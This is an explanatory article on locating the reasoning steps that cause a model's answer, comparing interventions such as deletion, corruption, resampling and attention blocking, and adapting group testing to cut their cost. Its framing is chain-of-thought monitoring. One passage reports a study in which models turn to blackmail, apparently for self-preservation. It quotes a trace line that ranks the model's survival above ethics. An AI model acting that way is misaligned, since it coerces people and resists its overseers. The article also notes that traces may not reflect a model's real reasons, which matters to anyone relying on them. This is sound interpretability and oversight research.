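# Finding the causally important steps in long model reasoning traces with few tests

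## The problem: which steps caused the answer, and why testing them all is expensive

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Given a competition mathematics problem, it may write hundreds of sentences of plans, calculations, doubts and corrections before giving a single number as its answer. The text between the question and the final answer is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Many models put special markers around the trace, which makes it easy to separate from the answer. In the notation of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the model receives a context C, writes a trace R = (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ), and then gives an answer A. Each Rᵢ is one of the n steps.

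A step is usually a sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, defend that choice as a compromise between tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes one at a time, which are too small to hold a coherent thought, and paragraphs, which tend to combine several pieces of reasoning. The choice is also partly a matter of convenience. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split their traces at blank lines instead, so the number of steps, n, in the same text can vary with how it is split.

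People who oversee AI systems read these traces to check what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, explains why this might work. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent reasoning therefore has to pass through the trace at some point. This means the trace contains some of the relevant reasoning, but the same paper calls traces incomplete representations of the reasoning behind an answer.

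OpenAI relies on this kind of reading. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) describe the ability to monitor models as a core part of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They say this monitoring has so far relied on the chain of thought, and they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

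### Reading a trace and intervening on it

*MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, distinguishes two ways to audit a trace. A passive readout looks for the diagnosis that the saved text already states. An active intervention cuts the text off partway and makes the model answer from what is left. Only the intervention gives evidence about what the model does with the content of the trace.

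The difference matters because a model can write a step and then not use it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) describes how a model could write down an intermediate result, then reach its answer through computation inside the network that doesn't use the written line. That line may be true and relevant, but the answer would have been the same without it.

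The wording of a step also doesn't reliably show whether it is causally important. Du and colleagues open with two steps from one trace on a geometry problem. The earlier step contains the words "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and a plan to check again. The later one contains "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both express routine self-doubt, and a reader would have little reason to rank one above the other. The researchers then had the model continue many times from just before and just after each step. The general doubt did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The doubt about point A, which uncovered a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

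Decisive steps can also look like asides. In one trace that Bogdan and colleagues examine, the model has to find how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplies five base-16 digits by four binary digits each and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead and working out the length from there. That sentence contains no calculation and mentions neither 19 nor the leading digit, but it turns the trace towards the right answer, and the calculations that follow mostly carry out its proposal. In a summary for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who judge importance by eye will often miss the sentence that matters most.

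For a safety auditor, the "answer" may be an action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) study a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Some of the traces contain sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The text alone doesn't show whether such a sentence states the model's motive or justifies a decision that had other causes. If it is only a justification, a developer who trained the model to stop producing such sentences would have fixed the wrong thing.

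To tell them apart, the auditor has to change a step and see whether the outcome changes. Here, a step is important if altering it changes the answer, under a stated intervention and a stated threshold. The intervention must be stated because a step may matter when it is deleted but not when it is replaced with a false sentence, or the reverse. The threshold is needed because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same model continuing from the same text can reach different answers on different runs. The answer counts as changed only if the share of runs ending in the original answer moves by more than the threshold.

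Testing every sentence takes a lot of computation because a single rollout, meaning one sampled continuation from a point in the trace to a final answer, gives little information about a share. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence. Their traces averaged 144 sentences, so at that rate explaining one answer takes about 14,400 rollouts, many of which are themselves long pieces of reasoning. If only a handful of the sentences matter, nearly all of those rollouts are used to test sentences that don't affect the answer.

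### Dorfman's pooled blood samples

Syphilis screening in the United States involved the same kind of waste during the Second World War. Every draftee's blood was analysed separately, and most of the results were negative. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing a little blood from several men and analysing the mixture. If a mixture of five samples is negative, one analysis clears all five men. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately, using blood left from the original draw, for six analyses in all.

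Whether this saves anything depends on how common the disease is and how large the pools are. Write p for the probability that a man is infected and g for the number of men in a pool. Each man accounts for 1/g of a pooled test. He also needs an individual test whenever his pool is positive, which happens unless all g men are healthy, so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^g. The expected number of tests per man is therefore

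$$\frac{1}{g} + 1 - (1 - p)^g.$$

Larger pools reduce the number of pooled tests per person but make each pool more likely to test positive. At a prevalence of 1%, the best pool size is 11, and the laboratory runs about 20% as many tests as individual testing would require. At 5%, the best pool size is five and the figure is 43%. The figure rises to 72% at a prevalence of 15% and 99% at 30%, where pooling saves almost nothing.

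Dorfman drew two conditions from this: the defect has to be rare, and testing a group has to be cheaper than testing its members separately. The pool size also has to suit the prevalence. *Detecting Deficiencies* (2014) gives the extreme example of a million people, 0.01% of whom carry a disease. Mixing all million samples would be pointless because the pool is practically certain to test positive. With sensible pool sizes, the scheme works well enough that the American Red Cross adopted it to screen donated blood for HIV and hepatitis, as *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) reports.

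Dorfman's note started the field now known as group testing. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) state its standard problem in *Group Testing*. Of n items, k are defective. A test on a pool of items is positive if the pool contains at least one defective item and negative otherwise. The problem is to determine how many tests are needed to find the defective items and which pools to test. Dorfman's two-round scheme is the simplest. Better schemes need a number of tests that grows roughly with k times the logarithm of n/k, which is far below n when k is small.

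### From blood samples to reasoning steps

In a trace, the items are the steps and the defective items are the important steps, so k is the number of important steps. A pool is a set of steps that the auditor alters together in a single intervention, and the test is positive if the answer changes.

Suppose a trace has 200 steps, two of which are important, and the auditor uses Dorfman's method with pools of ten. The first round takes 20 pooled tests. At most two pools are positive, and testing their members one by one takes at most 20 more, so the auditor runs at most 40 tests instead of 200. Dorfman's condition on the effort of a group test also looks easy to meet, since deleting ten steps before running the model takes no more runs than deleting one. If each test needs 100 rollouts, the total falls from 20,000 rollouts to at most 4,000.

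The arithmetic rests on three assumptions:

1. Few steps matter. *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) describes this restriction, called sparsity, as one that group testing always assumes. If a third of the steps in a trace were important, almost every pool of ten would be positive and the pooled tests would come on top of the individual ones.
2. A pool is positive exactly when it contains an important step. Blood chemistry comes close to guaranteeing this, because antigen from one infected man is still there after his sample has been mixed with healthy ones. The steps of an argument refer to one another, repeat one another and correct one another, and nothing comparable guarantees how several of them will behave when altered together.
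3. Results are reliable. Dorfman set laboratory mistakes aside and noted that the syphilis tests of the day could detect antigen even at great dilution. Aldridge and colleagues treat that as an idealisation, since a lot of healthy blood could in practice dilute the antigen below what a test can detect. With a language model the unreliability is there from the start: a changed answer may be the luck of one rollout, and a real change may fail to show up in a small sample.

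It is an open question how far each of these holds for real traces. The following sections examine this, using a few terms that are easiest to learn from an example small enough to check by hand.

### A trace with three steps

A model knows that a coin starts heads up, and has to say how it lies at the end of a short story. It writes three steps:

1. "I'll follow the moves in order."
2. "Ann turns the coin over."
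3. "Ben leaves it alone."

The model answers "tails". We assume that it makes no random errors and never goes back to the story, so its answer depends only on the starting position and the steps it is shown. Deleting step 2 changes the answer to "heads", while deleting step 1 or step 3 leaves it unchanged. So n is 3 and k is 1.

An auditor who knows that exactly one step in a three-step trace is important, but not which, can start by deleting steps 1 and 2 together. The answer changes, so the important step is one of those two. The auditor then deletes step 1 alone and the answer stays the same, so the important step is step 2. This takes two tests instead of three. The search is adaptive, meaning that it chooses each test after seeing the results of earlier ones. A nonadaptive search fixes all its pools, the groups of steps to delete together, in advance. It can't adjust to earlier results,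 but it can run every test at the same time. Sparsity means that the number of important steps, k, is small compared with the total number of steps, n. The one important step in three here barely meets that condition, but two in 200 would easily meet it.

The search also relied on the test being monotone, meaning that a positive pool stays positive when more steps are added. The test is monotone for the coin trace because deleting step 2 gives "heads" whether it is deleted alone or with step 1, step 3 or both.

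If step 3 is instead "Ben turns the coin over", the coin turns twice and the model answers "heads". Deleting either Ann's move or Ben's move alone changes the answer to "tails", so both steps are important. Deleting both gives "heads" again, so the pool tests negative even though it contains two important steps. The test is no longer monotone, and an auditor who started with that pool would wrongly rule out both steps.

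This is an interaction, meaning that altering several steps together has an effect that their separate effects do not predict. The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose Ben leaves the coin alone again, and step 1 is "The coin gets turned over exactly once". The answer is "tails". If the auditor deletes step 1, Ann's move still leads the model to "tails". If the auditor deletes Ann's move instead, step 1 still leads the model to "tails". If the auditor deletes both, the answer becomes "heads". These two steps are substitutes, since either is enough to produce the original answer. The trace is monotone, since adding step 3 to the pool makes no difference, but it still breaks the rule that a pool is positive only when it contains an important step. Using Dorfman's procedure, the auditor would find a positive pool, retest its members one at a time, and get a negative result for each. Testing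 every step individually from the outset, which pooling is supposed to replace because it takes so many tests, would do worse. It would return three negatives and no evidence that steps 1 and 2 affected the answer.

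## Ways of altering a step, and what each one measures

Deletion looked simple in the coin trace because the model wrote nothing after the change. With a real trace, the auditor must decide what to put in the step's place, what to do with the later steps, and whether the model may reason further before it answers. Each combination of these choices is a different intervention.

A slightly longer coin trace shows how much the choice matters. The coin again starts heads up, but the model now adds a fourth step:

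1. "I'll follow the moves in order."
2. "Ann turns the coin over."
3. "Ben leaves it alone."
4. "So the coin shows tails."

Assume that the model goes back to the story whenever it lists the moves. When it states a result, it works only from the starting position and the moves in the trace. When it has to answer at once, it copies the result from the trace if there is one, and otherwise works it out from the moves. Five interventions on step 2 then give these results:

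| Intervention on step 2 | What the auditor keeps | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Steps 1, 3 and 4 | The answer | "Tails", as before |
| Corruption to "Ann leaves the coin alone" | Steps 1, 3 and 4 | The answer | "Tails", as before |
| Forced answers just before and just after step 2 | Step 1, then steps 1 and 2 | The answer, once each time | "Heads", then "tails" |
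| Resampling with a different meaning | Step 1 | A new step 2, all later steps and the answer | "Tails", as before |
| Blocking attention to step 2 | The whole text | Nothing | The word "tails" in step 4 becomes less likely |

Deletion and corruption miss Ann's move because step 4 already contains its result. Resampling misses it because the model may start with "Let me reread the story" and then list the move anyway. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in real traces. Later steps left in place can still carry the deleted information, and a model that regenerates them can compensate for the change.

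### Deleting a step

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if removing it prevents the model from reaching the correct answer. They keep a subset T of the steps, append a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sample K = 5 answers. The sufficiency of the subset is the share of those answers that match the correct answer a\*:

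$$\text{Sufficiency}(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_j = a^*\right].$$

A subset passes if at least four of the five answers are correct. The model writes no new reasoning, so the test measures whether the remaining text supports the answer on its own. It doesn't measure whether the model would have filled the gap if allowed to continue.

A sentence that states the answer would pass this test on its own, as step 4 does in the coin trace. Nikankin and colleagues therefore remove every such "shortcut step" before they look for important ones. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model had 2,169 correct traces for problems it couldn't solve without reasoning. After the shortcut steps were removed, only 726 of those traces still led it to the correct answer.

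Deletion can also leave a text that the model would hardly ever write. To guard against this, Nikankin and colleagues measure the subset's perplexity, or how surprising the text is to the model. They rescale it so that the original trace scores 1 and giving the correct answer straight after the question scores 0. A subset must score at least 0.8.

### Corrupting a number or a premise

The auditor can also replace the step with a false one instead of leaving a gap. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) includes an early version of this test, in which a second language model adds mistakes to the reasoning. It also includes a useful control that paraphrases the reasoning while keeping its content. If rewording alone changes the answer, that change isn't evidence that the content mattered.

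Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make much smaller changes. They add small random amounts to the numbers in a step, cut off everything after it, and append "The final result is" so that the model has to answer. They then compare the model's probability of giving its original answer y\* when the step is intact (X = 1) and when its numbers are wrong (X = 0). The difference is an average treatment effect, the standard measure in experimental statistics of how much a treatment changes an outcome:

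$$\text{ATE}(c) = \Pr(y^* \mid C = c,\, do(X=1)) - \Pr(y^* \mid C = c,\, do(X=0)).$$

The notation do(X = 1) means that the experimenter sets X to 1 rather than just observing that value. C describes the context, which is the steps before the one being tested. C is 1 when those steps are intact, as the model wrote them, and 0 when the context is perturbed, meaning the researchers have also altered the numbers in all of those steps.

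Zhao and colleagues treat a step's effect in the intact context as its necessity, because it shows whether the model needs the step when the earlier reasoning is sound. They treat the effect in the perturbed context as the step's sufficiency, because it shows whether the step can produce the answer when the earlier reasoning is damaged.

Suppose a model calculates 48, then checks the calculation and gets 48 again. If the calculation is intact, altering the check might lower the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94, a necessity of 0.01. If the calculation is altered, the probability might be 0.60 with the check intact and 0.10 with it altered, a sufficiency of 0.50. The calculation and the check are substitutes, so an auditor who measured only necessity would dismiss the check. Zhao and colleagues found that necessity and sufficiency also differ for the same step in real traces. Their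 final score is the average of the two absolute values, which is 0.255 here. Because the score uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model towards a wrong answer also counts as one the model uses.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also define necessity and sufficiency, but they let the model continue after the change. They replace step sₜ with a corrupted version s̄ₜ, keep the steps before it, and have a model write new steps s′ after it. For a question q whose original trace S led to the correct answer y, the probability of necessity is

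$$\text{PN} = P\left(A_{do(s_{<t},\, \bar{s}_t,\, s'_{>t})} \neq y \mid A = y,\, S,\, q\right).$$

In words, given that the original trace produced the correct answer, this is the probability that the altered one would not. Their probability of sufficiency applies to the whole trace:

$$\text{PS} = P\left(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y,\, \bar{S},\, q\right).$$

This is the probability that supplying S would have corrected a wrong answer the model reached with other reasoning S̄, which may be empty.

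The combined measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the probability that the original trace S gives the correct answer and the altered trace S′ does not:

$$\text{PNS} = P(A_S = y,\; A_{S'} \neq y).$$

If the original trace always leads to y, the first condition always holds, and the expression reduces to 1 − P(A = y | do(S′)), which rollouts can estimate directly. If seven of ten rollouts from the altered step still end in y, the step scores 0.3.

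Studies also define success differently. Yu and colleagues have a second model judge whether each rollout is correct, coherent and logically sound. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) applies the same idea to ten questions but checks only the final answer. The original steps scored 0.41 on average, so replacing a step made the model fail in roughly four out of ten rollouts.

These definitions can classify a step differently from Zhao and colleagues' definition. Suppose a model reads a wrong number and corrects it two sentences later. The step looks necessary in Zhao and colleagues' test, which makes the model answer before it can correct the number, but dispensable in Yu and colleagues' test, which lets it recover. A claim that a step is "necessary" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

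The effect of a corruption can depend on how it is applied. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests premises in the question, using logic puzzles with invented categories and known proofs. It replaces a category word in a premise with a new made-up word, reruns the model, and records which steps reach a different conclusion. Replacing the word in every premise keeps the argument valid, but replacing it in only one premise breaks the argument there, and the break can spread to every later step.

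Both versions can be checked against the known proofs. On 50 puzzles with GPT-4o, the consistent replacement found about 82% of the true dependencies, and about 79% of those it flagged were real. The local replacement found about 90%, but only about 60% of those it flagged were real. Every dependency that the consistent replacement missed involved a premise like "Alex is a wumpus", which starts the argument but doesn't supply the category in the step's conclusion. Few interventions on reasoning traces can be checked against a correct answer, but these puzzles are far more regular than ordinary reasoning.

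### Corruption that finds the answer line

A corruption test may also find the sentence that states the answer instead of the computation behind it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose worked solutions usually end with a line like "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time and gave the result to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small language model. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it.

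Most of this 76-point loss in accuracy seems to depend on the answer line, so it is weak evidence that the model relies on the last steps of the calculation. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test on 300 problems, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 96% to 92%.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, and the answer line had a far larger effect on this model's accuracy. Accuracy was 100% when both were correct, 95% when only the reasoning was wrong, 40% when only the answer line was wrong, and 2% when both were wrong.

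The steps that appear important can even shift from the end of a solution to the start when the problems change. On GSM8K, another small model, Phi-3-mini, was sensitive to corruption in the last third. Garcia built problems whose solutions define the key quantities at the start and never restate the answer at the end. On these, corrupting the first third cut the same model's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third only cut it to 70%.

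The effect seems to weaken in larger models. When Garcia paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, Phi-4 (14B) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The main experiments also use short solutions that the models didn't write, so the size of the effect in long traces is uncertain. Still, Nikankin and colleagues lost two thirds of one model's traces after removing the shortcut steps, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to grade-school arithmetic.

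Removing the answer line isn't a neutral change either. In one version Garcia replaced it with a placeholder about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B responded by putting a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. Garcia recommends three controls for any corruption study:

- Test whether the model can answer from the question alone.
- Record where the trace states its answer.
- Corrupt every position instead of a chosen few.

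### Forcing an answer after each sentence

An auditor who wants to see how an answer develops can cut the trace off after each sentence and make the model answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors*, sampling 100 answers at every sentence. A sentence's score is the difference between the distribution of answers just before it and the distribution just after it. They measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

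$$D_{KL}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

For each possible answer a, the formula multiplies the logarithm of P(a)/Q(a) by P(a), then adds up the results. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when answers that are common under P become rare under Q.

In Du and colleagues' geometry trace, a sentence expressing doubt about point A raised the chance of one answer from 52% to 94%. If we group all other answers together, the divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.52 log(0.52/0.94) + 0.48 log(0.48/0.06), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The divergence is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model into an error can score as high as one that corrects an error.

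Calculations scored highest on this measure, which makes sense because a finished calculation changes what the model can answer immediately. The measure works poorly for steps whose effects come later. If the model always needs a late calculation to reach the right answer, forced answers will be wrong at every point before it, no matter how much the earlier steps contributed to that calculation.

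An auditor who relies on forced answers can miss an important step. The turning point of the base-16 trace is sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer there, accuracy was zero because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

### Resampling a step with a different meaning

Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish. Bogdan and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. They picked ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

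To test sentence Sᵢ, they keep the sentences before it and have the model write a new sentence Tᵢ, followed by the rest of the trace and an answer A′. They compare those answers with the answers A from rollouts that keep Sᵢ and continue from there. Often, though, the model simply writes the same sentence again in slightly different words, and that rollout gives little information about what happens without it. The researchers therefore count only replacements with a different meaning, written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ. This gives their counterfactual importance:

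$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right].$$

To compare meanings, a separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in the data. Replacements for calculations tend to be nearly identical to the original, while replacements for plans and expressions of doubt vary more. The filter therefore leaves the least data for sentences that the context almost dictates, and the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

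Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function. Calculations made up about 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14%. Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. They found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The two measures give high scores to different kinds of sentence in the same traces. Forced answers give calculations high scores because a calculation immediately changes what the model can conclude. Resampling gives a calculation a lower score if an earlier plan had already made it likely, and gives the plan a higher one. In the base-16 trace, accuracy under resampling falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model pursues the wrong answer of 20, and then rises sharply at sentence 13.

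The evidence comes from only ten problems, all chosen because the model's answers to them varied. Resampling needs that variation, because on a problem the model solves every time, nearly every sentence would score close to zero.

The effect of a replacement also depends on where the text comes from. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it couldn't. In a blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects near zero. Sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some of these thoughts they eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit.

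This pattern was much less clear in mathematics, where the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of resampled ones. Off-policy edits may therefore understate a step's importance in open-ended decisions, but not in every kind of task. Macar and colleagues also define a stricter version of counterfactual importance that counts only rollouts where the removed content never reappears.

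A step may score low under resampling because the model never used it, or because the model used it but could manage without it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) separates the two by keeping the whole trace and overwriting one step with text of the same length from another trace. For steps that were unnecessary when the model could regenerate, this changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while overwriting a neighbouring step lowered it by 2 points. The model was therefore barely using those steps on most tasks, but on a set of logic puzzles, overwriting them lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points.

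Li and colleagues alter the model instead of the text. They use unlearning, briefly retraining the model to make it less likely to write a given step after the steps before it. They then give the original and retrained models those earlier steps and compare how likely each is to give a fixed answer. No later text is present, so it can't compensate for the missing step or repeat its content. But each step needs its own round of training, and the score measures the model's tendency to compute the step, which isn't quite the same as its use of the written sentence.

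### Blocking attention to a step

A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence without changing the text. They then measure how much the model's predictions for each later token change, again using KL divergence, and average the changes within each later sentence.

The result shows which sentences depend directly on which others. In the base-16 trace, sentence 12, which introduces a recheck of the answer 20, strongly affects sentence 43, which identifies the conflict with 19. Resampling would combine this direct effect with all the indirect effects through the sentences in between. But blocking measures effects on later text, and a sentence can strongly affect the wording of the next few lines without affecting the answer.

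The method also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, where the context contains text it can't read, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) further objects that the method measures the overall change in predictions at a sentence's position rather than the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote.

### How far the measures agree

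Bogdan and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.20 between the effects from blocking attention and the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should dominate. Their third measure uses a few attention heads, the components that carry out attention, which concentrate on particular sentences. It records which sentences receive the most attention from these heads, without altering anything. Its correlation with a sentence's effects on later text under resampling was 0.22.

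The researchers regard these figures as substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation with blocking was positive in 19 of 20 traces, so there is some real agreement. But with a rank correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the other, so the top sentence on one measure may well not be near the top on another.

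A later replication found even less agreement. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to invented criminal cases in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme. In one case, a model had to decide whether a man with 47 grams of cocaine was a dealer or a heavy user. They resampled 18 of the 92 cases, those where repeated runs often gave different verdicts. Some sentences again mattered far more than others, but the most important ones mostly recalled facts of the case, and planning sentences no longer stood out. This may be because a verdict depends on weighing many facts, while a competition problem depends on finding the right approach.

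JeaniceK and colleagues found that the sentences that scored highest on one measure rarely scored highest on another. This is weak evidence, because they judged the overlap by eye and used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter one for measuring dependencies between sentences. They contrast their result with "high correlations" in *Thought Anchors*, but those correlations were about 0.2, so the two studies' results are closer than the contrast suggests.

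Some of the strongest long-range dependencies also linked sentences with nearly the same wording. For example, two sentences that were 16 sentences apart both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". Removing the first may have made the second harder to predict only because the model no longer had the phrase to copy.

Calling a step "important" therefore has no definite meaning until the auditor names the intervention. The intervention also determines which pooled tests are possible. Deletion, corruption and attention blocking can each alter steps scattered across a trace in a single test. Resampling can't do this as easily, because the model rewrites everything after the first altered step, including any later steps in the pool. Forcing an answer is even more restrictive, because cutting the trace at one point removes every step after it.

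## What one test costs, and how far its result can be trusted

The intervention also sets the price of a test. Some interventions make the model write thousands of new tokens, while others make it write almost none. The cost of a whole audit is roughly

$$\text{tokens} = \text{tests} \times \text{rollouts per test} \times \text{tokens written per rollout}.$$

This formula counts the text that the model generates and ignores running time. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways to use extra computation on a question, uses the same measure because a method's running time depends on the machine and on how many requests it processes at once. The formula also leaves out text that the model only reads. Reading takes less time per token because a model can process a long passage at once but must write new text one token at a time.

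### The price of resampling every sentence

The average trace in *Thought Anchors*, with its 144 sentences, ran to 4,208 tokens, or about 29 per sentence. Each of the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues sampled per sentence has to write everything from that sentence to the end. If the new text is about as long as the text it replaces, a rollout writes half a trace on average, and the total is

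$$144 \times 100 \times \frac{4{,}208}{2} \approx 30 \text{ million tokens}.$$

That is 7,200 times the length of the trace. Each comparison needs two sets of rollouts, one starting just before the sentence and one just after it. Neighbouring sentences share a set, because the rollouts that start just after sentence 5 also start just before sentence 6. An auditor who tests only sentence 5 has to generate both sets.

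Late sentences take much less computation to test than early ones. The model can store its internal results for the text before a sentence and reuse them in every rollout that starts there, so most of the computation goes into generating new text. A hundred rollouts take about 421,000 tokens from the first sentence and about 2,900 from the last. The first half of the sentences accounts for three quarters of the total tokens.

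Testing smaller steps takes even more compute. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for single tokens that sharply lower the chance of a correct answer. Running N rollouts from every position in a trace of T tokens takes about NT²/2 tokens. At the paper's 64 rollouts per position, a 4,208-token trace would need 567 million tokens. Most of the traces were shorter, but testing all 1,610 still took 4,047 hours on A100 processors. The average was about 0.6 hours for a grade-school problem and 7.5 hours for a problem from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition.

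### Cheaper tests

If a forced answer takes ten tokens, generating 100 of them after every sentence takes 144,000 tokens, less than half a percent of the number needed for resampling. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses only five short completions at each point. On grade-school problems with about five such points each, this took about 1,500 tokens per problem, compared with 235 for the original solution.

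The auditor can also avoid generating text altogether. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a span of the reasoning, such as one calculation, with placeholder tokens. They then run the network once over the existing text and see how the probability of the written answer changes:

$$D(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s}) - \log P(a \mid x, r).$$

Here x is the question, a the answer, r the reasoning, and r₋ₛ the reasoning with span s masked. A negative value means that masking made the answer less likely. Masking spans took five to ten passes per solution, whereas masking every token separately would have taken 200 to 500. The network outputs the probability directly, so the result has no sampling noise.

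The measurement has other problems. The model's initial training never included placeholder tokens in the middle of a text, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Longer spans also tended to produce larger drops, with a correlation of magnitude 0.56. Khandoga and colleagues expected this, since longer spans contain more reasoning, but it complicates pooling. Masking a pool of ten steps hides far more text than masking one step, so the same threshold may not suit both.

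Cutting long rollouts short is a riskier way to save tokens, because it can make unimportant text look important. Suppose a solution needs 3,000 tokens and the auditor caps each rollout at 1,024. Rollouts from token 1,500 are cut off before they finish, while rollouts from token 2,000 can finish, so the text in between looks important even if it contains only routine work. Bulut (2026) checked for this in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* by comparing each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens.

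The experiment tested two small models on 89 competition problems, giving 178 cases. Only one showed a breakthrough that survived the check. But 84 cases counted as unsolved, and in 43 others the model could already succeed within the first 16 tokens, so one in the remaining 51 is a fairer rate. That rate still suggests that most apparent breakthroughs came from the token limit.

### Which tests can cover several steps

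An auditor can test scattered steps together, such as steps 10, 60 and 120, by masking, deleting or corrupting them, or by blocking attention to them. Resampling doesn't allow this, because once the model has rewritten step 10 and continued from there, the original steps 60 and 120 no longer exist.

Resampling can still test a contiguous stretch. To test steps 10 through 20, for example, the auditor runs one set of rollouts from just before step 10 and another from just after step 20, then compares the answers. Two sets are enough for a stretch of any length, and forced answers work the same way. The table shows how much compute each method would need for 144 separate tests, assuming ten-token answers.

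| Test | Tokens written in 144 tests | Steps it can test together |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 100 rollouts each | 30 million | A contiguous stretch |
| Cutting the trace, 100 forced answers each | 144,000 | A contiguous stretch |
| Deletion, 100 forced answers each | 144,000 | Any set |
| Masking, one pass each | None | Any set |

Comparing the two ends of a stretch shows only the net change. In one trace that Ko and colleagues examined, the chance of a correct answer fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at a later one. It then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic. A test of the whole stretch would have shown a rise of 11 percentage points but neither fall.

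Ko and colleagues identified 709 sharp falls using rollouts from every token. When they compared only the ends of four-token chunks, they found only 41% of these falls, and with 32-token chunks they found 35%. About four in ten of the chunks they flagged contained no sharp fall, sometimes because several small falls had added up. A 32-token chunk is about as long as one sentence in *Thought Anchors*, so even a test of a single sentence can miss opposing effects within it. The experiment doesn't show how often neighbouring sentences cancel each other out.

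### How many rollouts a result needs

A small sample can easily give the wrong result. Bulut initially ran four rollouts at each point and required at least three correct answers. A model whose true success rate is 50% passes that test 31% of the time. Requiring at least six correct answers out of eight lowers the figure to 14%.

The number of rollouts needed depends mostly on the size of the change. Let p₁ be the share of rollouts that give the original answer before the intervention, p₂ the share after it, and p̄ their average. The standard formula for the number of rollouts in each of the two sets is

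$$m = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

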